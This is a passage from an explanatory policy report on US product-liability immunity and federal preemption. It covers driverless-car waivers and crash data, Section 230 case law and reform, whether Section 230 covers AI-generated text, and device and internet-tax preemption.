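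A driving standard would also limit the states, because the federal ceiling on car safety would extend to how well a vehicle drives. NHTSA says it wants a single national standard to replace the current patchwork of state rules.

### What the states control

States license drivers, register vehicles and set traffic laws, so they effectively decide whether driverless fleets may operate. California requires one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to drive on public roads and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. Arizona has required much less. The federal waiver did not override state requirements. After receiving it, Zoox still had to satisfy Nevada and California regulators before it could charge for rides, Smart Cities Dive reports.

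Some local rules resemble the federal cap on a smaller scale. A bill before the District of Columbia's council would limit each operator to 200 vehicles and let the city regulate remote operators' hours, according to Rogers (2026) in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*.

### The Uber and Cruise accidents

The two accidents that did most to shape public opinion of driverless cars both involved converted cars that needed no waiver.

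On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own software was driving, which was legal because no federal standard required such braking. The backup driver was streaming a television show on her phone.

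Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days later, and Uber soon closed its Arizona program. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The NTSB mainly blamed her inattention, but also Uber's weak safety management and Arizona's insufficient oversight. It asked NHTSA to require companies to submit safety assessments of their testing, which had been voluntary. NHTSA did not, but in 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

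On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, a modified Chevrolet Bolt. The Cruise car braked but hit her, wrongly registered the impact as a side collision, and pulled toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days and recalled 950 cars. NHTSA enforced its 2021 crash-reporting order against Cruise, which agreed in September 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty for leaving the dragging out of its reports. That November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business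 in December 2024.

In both cases the state acted within weeks because it could withdraw permission to operate, while federal action took much longer. NHTSA had no waiver to revoke in either case and had to rely on its powers over defects and reporting, so the comparison is a little unfair to the agency. But it explains why states object to losing control over how driverless cars perform.

### How often driverless cars crash

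The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that auto insurers fund. Its researchers started with the crash reports that companies sent NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes in which the automation was not engaged, which left 736. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of these to the police. For example, they counted every crash in which an airbag deployed but excluded one in which somebody complained of pain and then left.

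Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes its mileage, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Waymo had 64 qualifying crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or roughly 1.3 per million miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) and the underlying paper, *Rise of the machines*, compare this rate with the rate of police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same places and years.

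| Type of crash or place | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Crashes with injuries | 81% lower |
| Rear-ending another vehicle | 91% lower |
| Being rear-ended | 40% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin (few crashes) | 4% higher |

Human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance, compared with Waymo's 64. Accounting only for chance, the true reduction could be roughly 59 to 75 percent, so luck does not explain the result. The method is also biased against Waymo because people fail to report about half of their crashes, which makes the human rate too low. However, Waymo chooses where and in what conditions its cars run, and the researchers had to rely on the companies' descriptions of each crash.

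The study covers too few miles to show much about deaths. Americans die in traffic at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause less than one death in 50 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it has a lower death rate.

Waymo's record is good evidence that its software drives well in certain cities, but it is not evidence about the waiver, because Waymo drove all of these miles without one. Zoox had ten police-reportable crashes in the same data, but nobody outside the company can calculate its crash rate. NHTSA received reports of 517 automated vehicle crashes between June and December 2025, but it had no matching mileage total, so these reports don't provide a crash rate either.

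Crash rates also miss some problems. In July 2026 Morrison wrote to developers about a pattern of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other first responders, and Zoox recalled its whole fleet because its software might not detect heavy smoke. Robotaxis have also driven around stopped school buses and frozen at busy intersections. NHTSA says its contacts with companies over reported crashes contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. The agency depends on companies to report their own crashes. Besides the Cybercab audit, it opened an investigation in August 2025 into why Tesla had reported numerous crashes months late instead of within five days, according to Newsday.

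### The bills to raise the cap

Congress has considered raising the cap since 2017. Most of the bills would also have barred states from setting their own performance rules for driverless vehicles, while letting states keep control of registration, licensing and traffic law.

| Bill | Effect on the cap | State rules | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act, 2017 | 25,000 a year, rising to 100,000 | Bars state rules on design, construction and performance | Passed the House but not the Senate |
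| AV START Act, 2017 | 15,000 a year, rising to 80,000 | Similar | Cleared a Senate committee but got no floor vote |
| Guthrie draft, 2026 | 90,000 a year | Not its main subject | The bill cleared committee without major driverless-car provisions |
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | No waiver needed for missing manual controls | Limits state and local authority | Cleared a subcommittee 12–11 |
| BUILD America 250 Act, 2026 | Covers trucks and buses only | Applies existing federal limits on state truck-safety rules | Cleared a House committee 62–2 |

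The House passed the first bill by voice vote, but several Democratic senators blocked its Senate counterpart over safety concerns and contracts that would force injured riders into private arbitration. Uber's fatal crash happened during that dispute. A 2021 attempt to add a similar increase to another bill also failed.

The figure of 90,000 comes from a draft by Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* reports that the draft would also have extended the term to five years, though the article wrongly gives the current term as one year. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that by June the committee had approved Guthrie's vehicle safety bill without any major provisions on driverless cars.

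The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would avoid the cap on waivers. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (Bilirakis, 2026) would bar federal standards from requiring manual controls in a fully driverless vehicle if passengers can order it to stop safely and then get out. Manufacturers would have to prepare a safety case before selling such a vehicle, but would show it to NHTSA only on request. They would also have to report their mileage every quarter, which would fix the worst gap in the crash data. The bill would therefore allow an unlimited number of these vehicles, but without the review that waivers require.

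Representative Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had sponsored the bill with the Republican Bob Latta, withdrew her support and voted against that version. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), members worried about the loss of state authority and about insufficient data, but Dingell still expected a bipartisan law.

### Is 2,500 the right number?

Developers argue that designing a vehicle from scratch is too expensive if they can make only 2,500 a year. By comparison, New York City alone licenses more than 13,000 yellow taxis. A cap by manufacturer also favors converted cars over purpose-built ones, although a cabin without a steering wheel might suit passengers better and has no bearing on how well the software drives. In *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the Zoox waiver would speed up the spread of safe technology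 and help keep the country ahead in it. Companies also argue for preempting state rules on the grounds that a car cannot change its software at every state line.

Safety groups such as Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety have opposed a higher cap before NHTSA has a standard for driving. They can point out that pedestrians, unlike robotaxi passengers, do not choose the risk. States object that preemption would take away their rules while the federal ones are still years off. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the SELF DRIVE draft would have major implications for state and local regulation. Latta, the draft's sponsor, presents it as filling a gap in federal safety law, according to Briceno's *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (2026).

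The cap reduces the harm from a bad design and the benefit of a good one by the same factor. As a rough illustration, suppose that a robotaxi drives 50,000 miles a year, about four times as much as an ordinary car. A full fleet of 5,000 under the current limits would drive 250 million miles a year, a distance over which average human drivers would have about three deaths. If the software were twice as dangerous as people, the fleet would cause about three extra deaths a year, and if it were half as dangerous, it would prevent one or two. Guthrie's draft would have allowed one company 450,000 vehicles over five years. With that many on the road, the same assumptions give about 270 extra deaths a year or about 135 prevented.

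The argument for starting with a cap is that nobody knows in advance which kind of design a company has. A full fleet under the present limit would produce useful evidence about deaths within a year or two, if the company published its mileage. That supports keeping the first waiver small and giving a larger one to companies with a good record. Current law does not allow the larger waiver on the grounds driverless cars use. The 2017 bills would have raised the cap over time.

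The 62–2 vote on the truck bill suggests that lawmakers can agree when the requirements are stricter. The bill would give the Transportation Department two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. It would also require a person on board school buses and trucks carrying hazardous cargo. All of these bills lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. NHTSA's rewrite of the equipment standards does not depend on that deadline.

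## Immunity from lawsuits: online platforms

People hurt by a supplement or a driverless car can usually sue the company behind it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 often prevents people hurt by something posted online from suing the platform, so they can sue only whoever posted it, if they can find that person. No federal safety agency oversees websites, so lawsuits were the main legal check on them. The immunity covers a service from its first day, whereas a 1994 law protects makers of small aircraft only from suits over old planes.

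### Two rulings about message boards

American libel law has long held newspapers liable for what they choose to print, but distributors such as newsstands and bookshops liable only if they knew or had reason to know that they were selling something libelous. In the 1990s, judges had to decide whether an online service was more like a newspaper or a distributor.

CompuServe, an online service, carried a gossip newsletter about journalism that an outside company wrote and uploaded. A would-be competitor sued over statements in it. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York ruled for CompuServe, which had no chance to read the newsletter before it appeared and no reason to know what was in it.

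*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) had the opposite outcome. An anonymous user of a Prodigy message board had accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. Prodigy advertised itself as a family service and had content guidelines, software that screened for offensive words, and board leaders who could delete posts. A New York judge held that this made Prodigy a publisher. The brokerage's founder and its president later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, so the firm had sued Prodigy over accusations that were broadly right.

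After the two rulings, a service that removed nothing was safer from lawsuits than one that removed some bad posts and missed others. Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote Section 230 to change that.

### The statute clause by clause

Under the main clause, no one who runs or uses an online service may be treated as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. A person who forwards another's email is therefore protected. The clause does not protect authors, whom the U.S. Code defines broadly as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a site that helps write an illegal post loses its protection for that post.

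Under another clause, a service is not liable for removing, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable," even if the Constitution protects the material. The clause also covers companies that supply filtering tools to others.

Much of Section 230's practical effect comes from its clause on state law, because most injury suits rest on state law. States may enforce laws consistent with Section 230, but "no cause of action may be brought" under a state or local law that is inconsistent with it. Congress therefore combined immunity with preemption and did not replace the displaced state law with a federal safety rule. The only duty it attached, in 1998, requires providers to tell customers that parental-control tools are commercially available.

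The immunity does not apply to federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, so federal prosecutors can charge a website's owners and a film studio can sue over pirated movies. There is no general exception for state criminal law, but the 2018 amendment added one for sex trafficking.

### *Zeran* and the end of liability on notice

After the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, an unknown person posted ads on an America Online (AOL) message board for T-shirts joking about the attack. The ads gave the first name and phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. He received death threats and, at the worst point, an abusive call about every two minutes. According to the Digital Media Law Project, AOL removed the ads but did not post a retraction, and similar messages kept appearing for several weeks.

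Zeran argued that Section 230 had ended only a publisher's liability, and that AOL was still liable as a distributor because it knew about the ads after his complaints. In *Zeran v. America Online*, Wilkinson (1997) rejected this argument on behalf of a unanimous appeals court. He reasoned that a distributor is one kind of publisher, and that liability after notice would defeat the purpose of the law. A service would be liable for leaving a post up but not for taking it down, so it would tend to take down whatever anyone complained about.

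That incentive could be strong. Suppose, as an invented example, that a post earns a site one cent, one complaint in 10,000 leads to a lawsuit, and defending the suit costs $100,000. Keeping the post after a complaint then costs the site $10 on average, a thousand times what the post earns, so the site will delete it whether or not the complaint is true. With full immunity, the expected cost falls close to zero. The site then has little legal reason to remove even a post it knows to be false and dangerous, though advertisers, users or its own staff may still push it to.

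*Zeran v. AOL* (1998), an article in the Journal of Internet Law, argued that the Fourth Circuit had read the statute too broadly. Critics of the ruling argue that the rule in *Cubby* could have survived, because Congress wrote "publisher," wanted to overturn the Prodigy decision, and did not mention distributors in the text. Justice Clarence Thomas made a similar argument in 2020. Courts mostly followed the ruling, and a casebook that reprints the opinion, *Zeran v. American Online Inc* (1997), describes it as followed "in virtually every case since."

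### A hard case: *Herrick v. Grindr*

Matthew Herrick's ex-boyfriend set up fake profiles in his name on Grindr, a gay dating app. More than a thousand people contacted Herrick at home and at work, many expecting him to act out rape fantasies, according to Art Leonard Observations' *Herrick Loses 2nd Circuit Appeal in Grindr Cyberharassment Case*. Herrick said that he complained to Grindr dozens of times without result, and that a rival app, Scruff, removed similar profiles and blocked the ex-boyfriend within a day.

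Herrick's lawyers argued that the Grindr app was a defective product because it had no working way to keep out an abusive user. Goldberg (2019), in *Herrick v. Grindr*, described the question as whether the immunity had any meaningful limits.

A federal judge dismissed nearly all of the case in 2018, and the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Herrick v. Grindr LLC* (2019). The judges applied the usual three-part test: Grindr ran an online service, another person supplied the harmful information, and the claims would hold Grindr responsible as the publisher of that information. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2019.

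The ruling follows from *Zeran*, since the fake profiles caused the harm and blocking them is a form of moderation. But Zeran did not know who his harasser was, whereas Herrick did and had told Grindr. Supporters of the immunity answer that the harasser can still be sued and prosecuted. Those remedies are slow when strangers may arrive at the victim's door the same evening, and only Grindr could disable the profiles immediately.

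### Did the immunity build the American internet industry?

Jeff Kosseff, a law professor, titled his 2019 history of Section 230 *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet*. The argument for this view is roughly that sites hosting other people's posts cannot check them all, and that if they were liable for what they missed, they would delete a great deal of lawful speech or never open, and investors would stay away. On this account, Congress removed that risk in 1996, more fully than other rich countries did, and American companies came to dominate the industry.

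Users upload hundreds of hours of video to YouTube every minute, and no staff could check every clip for libel before it appears.

Evidence from copyright, which Section 230 does not cover, gives some support to the claim that liability leads to excessive removal. A 1998 law protects a site from most copyright damages if, among other things, it promptly removes material after the copyright owner sends a notice. In 2016 Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield published a study, partly funded by Google, of a large sample of these notices. About one in 25 targeted material that did not match the work supposedly copied, and more than a quarter were of doubtful validity for other reasons. Litigation can also bankrupt a company that has done nothing illegal. The video site Veoh went bankrupt in 2010 after years of fighting a record company's copyright suit, although the courts sided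 with Veoh.

YouTube started in 2005 under copyright's notice-and-takedown rule, survived a billion-dollar copyright suit and became the largest video site in the world. Copyright was probably a bigger legal danger to a video site than libel. Conditional protection was enough for YouTube to attract users and a buyer, which makes it harder to argue that the industry needed unconditional protection from other legal claims.

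Several studies, all industry-funded, have tried to measure the effect of liability rules on investment. The Harvard economist Josh Lerner wrote one in 2011 for the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The consultancy Oxera produced one for Google in 2015, and NERA, another consultancy, produced one for the Internet Association, a trade group, in 2017. In 2019 the Copia Institute, a think tank connected to the news site Techdirt, published a comparison with Europe sponsored by the trade group NetChoice.

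| Study | Finding | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lerner, 2011 | A 2008 copyright ruling added $728 million to $1.3 billion of US venture investment in cloud computing over two and a half years | Concerns copyright, and the period includes the financial crisis |
| Oxera, 2015 | Clearer protection would raise start-up success rates by 4 to 24 percent in four countries | Models outcomes rather than observing them |
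| NERA, 2017 | Weaker protection would cost the US 425,000 jobs and $44 billion of output a year | Combines Section 230 with the copyright rule and depends on assumptions about what sites would do |
| Copia Institute, 2019 | US internet companies were five times as likely as European ones to raise more than $10 million | Does not separate liability law from other differences |

Lerner's study has the best design, because it compares investment before and after a legal change, in the United States and in Europe. It suggests that investors care about legal risk, but it provides little evidence of how much Section 230 in particular was worth.

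Europe's rules were also less harsh than the argument implies. Since 2000, European Union law has protected hosting companies until they know about illegal material, after which they must act quickly. This is close to the rule Zeran wanted. Europe trails the United States in operating systems, smartphones and online retail too, where user posts matter much less. If the immunity were the main cause, the gap should be much wider for sites built on user posts than for other technology companies, but none of the four studies tests this.

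American success has other explanations. The country has a huge market with one main language, far more venture capital than Europe, and universities and defense agencies that built the early internet. Privacy law was lighter, and from 1998 Congress barred new taxes on internet access. The law professor Anupam Chander argued in 2014 that law made Silicon Valley, but he credited Section 230 together with the copyright rule and weak privacy law, so even his sympathetic account doesn't isolate the effect of Section 230. Amazon, Yahoo and eBay all started before the act passed.

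The immunity probably matters most to small sites with many posts and little money, such as local forums and review sites. Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, has estimated that an early motion to dismiss costs up to about $80,000 and that a case that reaches the exchange of evidence can cost $500,000 or more. Unlike a big platform, a hobbyist's forum cannot afford that. Many suits would fail even without the immunity. In a 2020 review of more than 500 decisions, the Internet Association itself found that Section 230 was the main basis for only 42 percent.

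### Why court records understate the harm

Nobody has a good estimate of how many injuries the immunity has left without a remedy. Usually, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, finds that the claim treats the site as a publisher, and dismisses the case before the parties exchange documents. In *Herrick*, for example, no court established how many complaints Grindr received or whether it could have blocked the ex-boyfriend. Other victims presumably never sued because a lawyer told them they would lose.

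A lack of court findings against platforms is therefore poor evidence that they did no harm. Counting dismissed cases would not measure harm either, since some of the allegations were surely false or exaggerated. Surveys of online harassment count abuse, but abuse also happens in countries without such an immunity, and the surveys cannot show how much less there would be if platforms were liable.

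### The 2018 sex-trafficking exception as a test

Congress has narrowed the immunity for one kind of harm, which provides a partial test of what happens when immunity is removed. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Backpage, a classified-ad site, from suits by girls whom traffickers had advertised there. Congress responded in April 2018 with a law known as FOSTA. It declared that Section 230 was "never intended" to protect sites that unlawfully promote prostitution, allowed victims' civil suits and state prosecutions for trafficking, and created a new federal crime. The exception also applied to past conduct.

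Sites reacted quickly. Craigslist closed its personal ads in March 2018, before the bill was law, saying it could not risk liability for what users might post. Most of those ads had nothing to do with trafficking. This is the excessive removal that Wilkinson predicted, and some of the best direct evidence for that side of the argument.

There is much less evidence that the law helped prosecutors. GAO reported in 2021 that the Justice Department had charged the new crime in only one case. Prosecutors told GAO that the law was still new and that older statutes had worked well. GAO also found that after 2018 the commercial sex market had scattered to sites based abroad and to dating, messaging and social media apps, which made evidence harder to gather.

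The scattering of the online sex ad market is hard to attribute to FOSTA, because the FBI seized Backpage, the dominant site, on April 6, 2018, five days before the president signed the law. The FBI used powers that Section 230 had never restricted, and closing Backpage would have scattered the market anyway.

Weak evidence suggests that the law made sex workers less safe. Hacking//Hustling, a sex workers' group, surveyed a non-random sample of about a hundred people who worked online, and a third reported more violence from clients. The economists Scott Cunningham, Gregory DeAngelo and John Tripp studied an earlier period, when Craigslist opened its erotic section in different cities at different times, and estimated that the openings reduced murders of women by 10 to 17 percent. Most murdered women are not sex workers, so the true effect was probably smaller.

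Victims have also found the exception narrower than they hoped. In 2022 a federal appeals court held in a case against Reddit that a plaintiff must show that the site itself knowingly took part in or benefited from trafficking, not just that it knew traffickers used it. FOSTA therefore scared lawful services away without making it easy for victims to win lawsuits against careless ones. Congress has not tried an exception that protects any site with a reasonable system for handling complaints, which might have worked differently.

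### Claims about design

Plaintiffs have had more success by arguing, as Herrick did, that the product itself was dangerous. This argument began to succeed in earnest with *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men died in a car that hit a tree at more than 110 miles per hour, shortly after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the parents sue because Snap had made the filter and could have removed it without policing anyone's messages.

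Courts now ask whether the duty a company allegedly broke would require it to monitor what users post. The answer is often unclear for features that select and display posts.

| Case | What the plaintiffs blamed | Did Section 230 block the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| *Herrick v. Grindr*, 2019 | No effective way to exclude an impersonator | Yes |
| *Lemmon v. Snap*, 2021 | The speed filter | No |
| *Anderson v. TikTok*, 2024 | Recommending a deadly "blackout challenge" to a 10-year-old | No |
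| *Doe v. Twitter*, 2025 | Child abuse images left online, and poor tools for reporting them | In part |
| Massachusetts's case against Meta, 2026 | Design features that allegedly hook teenagers | No |

The TikTok ruling went furthest. The Supreme Court had suggested in 2024 that a platform's curation of posts can be its own speech under the First Amendment. The appeals court concluded from this that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, which Section 230 does not cover. *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* (Calvert, 2026) describes lower courts still working out how the constitutional and statutory protections fit together. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, fears that excluding all recommendation algorithms from the immunity would seriously damage online speech. In *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a case in New York's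 highest court, the institute proposed keeping the immunity unless the algorithm contributes to the illegality by more than amplifying a post.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, argues that design and content cannot be separated. It told the Massachusetts court that without users' posts nobody would use Instagram or become addicted to it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta's Legal Shield Meets Pivotal Test in Teen Addiction Case*. This is a serious argument about infinite scroll, which would be harmless on an empty feed. But a casino could also claim that gamblers are hooked on the cards, not on the free drinks and lack of clocks. Meta's argument is also weaker for notifications at 2 a.m. and for letting in children under 13. In August 2026 Meta asked the US Supreme Court to reverse the Massachusetts ruling, as MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive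 algorithms* (2026) reports, and filed a similar petition over a ruling in Nevada.

Courts still apply the immunity to some claims. Twitter, now X, kept its protection against federal claims and some product claims over the abuse images, according to Mealey's *High Court Distributes Petition For Conference In CDA Violations Suit Against X* (2026). Two Rohingya women who blame Facebook's algorithms for the destruction of their villages in Myanmar have asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider their case, and Meta opposes the request.

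### The trials of 2026

Thousands of families, school districts and states have sued social media companies over harm to young people. Juries first heard such claims in early 2026. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a 20-year-old woman and awarded $6 million. Meta argued that Section 230 protected it from liability because the woman was addicted to other people's content. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge let the verdict stand in June, and both companies have appealed.

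In March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about safety. In August, a judge found that Meta's platforms were a significant contributing cause of a teenage mental health crisis in the state and ordered the company to pay for a $567 million fund. The state also wanted the court to make Meta remove features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. According to *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026), the judge left those features to lawmakers, partly because such an order might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment.

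Later that month, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general days into a trial in Oakland, California, without admitting wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, put its value at up to $17.1 billion. About $12 billion is guaranteed, and most of the rest depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms. Meta must limit teenagers' access at night, hide like counts by default, offer a chronological feed, and distinguish between children, teenagers and adults with a set level of accuracy. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies.

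These terms are the closest thing the United States has to national safety rules for social media, and they came from lawsuits that Meta said Section 230 barred. Supporters of liability can fairly say that such suits produced safety rules when Congress had not. Opponents can answer that a few lawyers and attorneys general negotiated rules for a whole industry in private, with no public comment. The public may not learn whether the rules work, because the states apparently must keep the audit reports confidential.

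The evidence about harm is still thin. The Los Angeles case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what the other cases are worth. One verdict is not enough to value the more than 3,000 cases in the same California proceeding, which would total over $18 billion at $6 million each. Companies have since settled most of the next test cases before a jury could decide them. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) quotes the law professor Gregory Dickinson, who thinks the companies have decent defenses on causation but fear a massive verdict. Settlements keep documents out of public view, much as early dismissals used to.

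### A defense to liability

Section 230 also gives platforms less procedural protection than it once did. The trial judge in the federal litigation against Meta dismissed some claims under it and let others proceed, and Meta sought to appeal immediately. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided on August 10, three Ninth Circuit judges refused to hear the appeal. They held that Section 230 is a defense to liability and gives no right to avoid a trial, so a platform must normally wait for a final judgment before appealing. They noted that Congress says so plainly when it wants to bar the suit itself, as when it made vaccine makers and others "immune from suit and liability" in public health emergencies.

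Masnick and Beadon object in their Techdirt coverage, *section 230*, that the whole point of the law is to get bad cases thrown out early. They cite a judge's 2008 warning that websites would otherwise face "death by ten thousand duck-bites," and Kosseff's account of the drafting, in which Congress added the words "no cause of action may be brought" to stop litigation. The judges thought the words might cover only suits seeking court orders rather than money.

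The practical loss is narrower than the objection implies, because trial judges can still dismiss a case at the start or allow an early appeal on a doubtful point, though the judge in Meta's case declined to allow one. But a small site whose judge does neither may now have to settle a case that it would have won on appeal.

### Bills to repeal it

Members of both parties in Congress want to end Section 230, but for different reasons. Many Democrats think platforms leave up too much harmful material, while many Republicans think they remove too much conservative speech. In 2024 the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House Energy and Commerce Committee drafted a bill to end it after 2025. In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham proposed to repeal it two years after enactment. Both proposals set a future end date to force a negotiation, and neither has become law.

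If Congress repealed Section 230, courts would go back to the rules of *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont*, and sites might again be safest from lawsuits if they moderated nothing. Platforms would still not be liable for everything, because the First Amendment would protect much of what they host and remove. Lawmakers have found it easier to agree on children's safety, but the House and Senate differ there too. The House passed a bill in June 2026 that faced a competing Senate measure, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

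### Text written by AI

Congress wrote Section 230 for services that carry other people's words, and the immunity ends where a company is responsible even "in part" for creating the information. Because a chatbot composes its own answers, most lawyers doubt that the immunity covers them. Cox and Wyden have both said that it does not. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 hearing that AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting content, functions that the statute lists for protected software.

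Defenders of coverage can point to that same list. They can compare a language model, which learns from text that others wrote and responds to a user's prompt, to a search engine, which is protected when it shows a short extract from a web page. The comparison fits a tool that quotes a page word for word, but it fits poorly when the tool invents an accusation. Summaries fall in between, and a court might have to decide whether the false statement came from the source or from the model.

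Immunity also depends on who is sued. If a person posts an AI-written lie on a message board, the board keeps its immunity because somebody else supplied the text. The company whose model wrote the lie has a weaker claim to immunity. The law firm Crowell warns in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* that features that generate new content may lose both Section 230 and First Amendment protection, and it advises companies to keep them clearly separate from features that only recommend users' posts.

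AI companies have mostly not relied on the immunity so far. When ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, Walters sued OpenAI for libel. OpenAI won in a Georgia court in 2025 on ordinary libel-law grounds, including that its warnings about errors meant a reasonable reader would not take the answer as fact. In another case, a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. The judge let most of the case go ahead, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026.

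In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to explicitly exclude generative AI from Section 230, but the Senate did not pass it. No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers generative AI. Until one does, an AI company cannot count on the early dismissal of lawsuits that websites received for most of the past three decades.

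## Blocking state rules: internet taxes, derivatives and mortgages

Congress blocked state taxes on internet access in 1998 and, in 2000, state gambling laws that might have covered derivatives. As with Section 230, it put no federal rule in their place. In 2004 a federal regulator exempted national banks from state mortgage laws and set a looser federal standard instead. In all three cases, no federal agency had examined the products before federal law displaced the states' rules. Makers of approved medical devices are also protected from state law, but only after their devices pass federal review.

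### Preemption after federal review: *Riegel v. Medtronic*

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to clear Charles Riegel's coronary artery. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery and sued the maker, Medtronic, under New York law. The doctor had inflated the balloon beyond the pressure on its label, but the legal question was whether the FDA's premarket approval of the catheter barred the suit.

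The medical device law of 1976 bars state requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Supreme Court that premarket approval imposes federal requirements, because the company must then make the device almost exactly as the FDA approved it. A verdict that the design should have been safer would add a state requirement, so the statute bars the suit. Scalia also argued that a jury sees the patient injured by the device but not the patients it helped, whereas the FDA considers both groups.

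The vote was 8 to 1. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2012), the ruling blocks claims over design, testing, manufacturing, labeling and marketing to the extent that they impose requirements different from the FDA's. A patient can still sue a company that broke the FDA's requirements.

The protection depends on how closely the FDA reviewed the device. By the Court's figures, the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for premarket approval and about 20 on a clearance, the lighter route for products equivalent to one already on sale. In 1996 the Court allowed state suits over a cleared device, and in *Riegel* it explained that clearance is "focused on equivalence, not safety," as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2008) notes. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices and approved 32, so most devices remained open to suits.

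Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the 1976 law to protect patients, not to take away their right to sue. In 2007, Medtronic stopped selling the Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, because it could fracture. Doctors had already implanted about 268,000 of them. Courts later dismissed patients' suits because of *Riegel*, although the FDA had approved the wire as a change to an earlier device, without clinical trials of the wire itself. The FDA had at least reviewed the wire and could act against it, whereas the supplement preemption bill now before the House would displace state rules for products that no agency reviews.

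### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

The 1998 act barred states and localities from taxing customers' monthly bills for internet access. It also barred two states from taxing the same online purchase without giving credit for each other's tax, and it barred higher tax rates on goods sold online than on the same goods sold in a shop.

The act did not exempt online shopping from sales tax, though people often assume it did. Many online shoppers paid no sales tax because the Supreme Court had held in 1992 that a state could not make a seller collect its tax unless the seller had a physical presence there. Buyers still owed the tax, but few paid it. The Court abandoned the physical-presence rule in 2018, and the 1998 act did not prevent that.

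Thirteen states that already taxed internet access in 1998 could continue, but only seven still did by 2016. The table is based on the Congressional Research Service account of each renewal.

| Year of law | Ban extended to | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | November 1, 2003 | None |
| 2004 | November 1, 2007 | Added broadband over phone lines and left out internet phone calls |
| 2007 | November 1, 2014 | States that had repealed their old taxes could not bring them back |
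| 2014 | December 11, 2014 | None |
| 2014 | October 1, 2015 | None |
| 2015 | December 11, 2015 | None |
| 2015 | December 22, 2015 | None |
| 2015 | October 1, 2016 | None |
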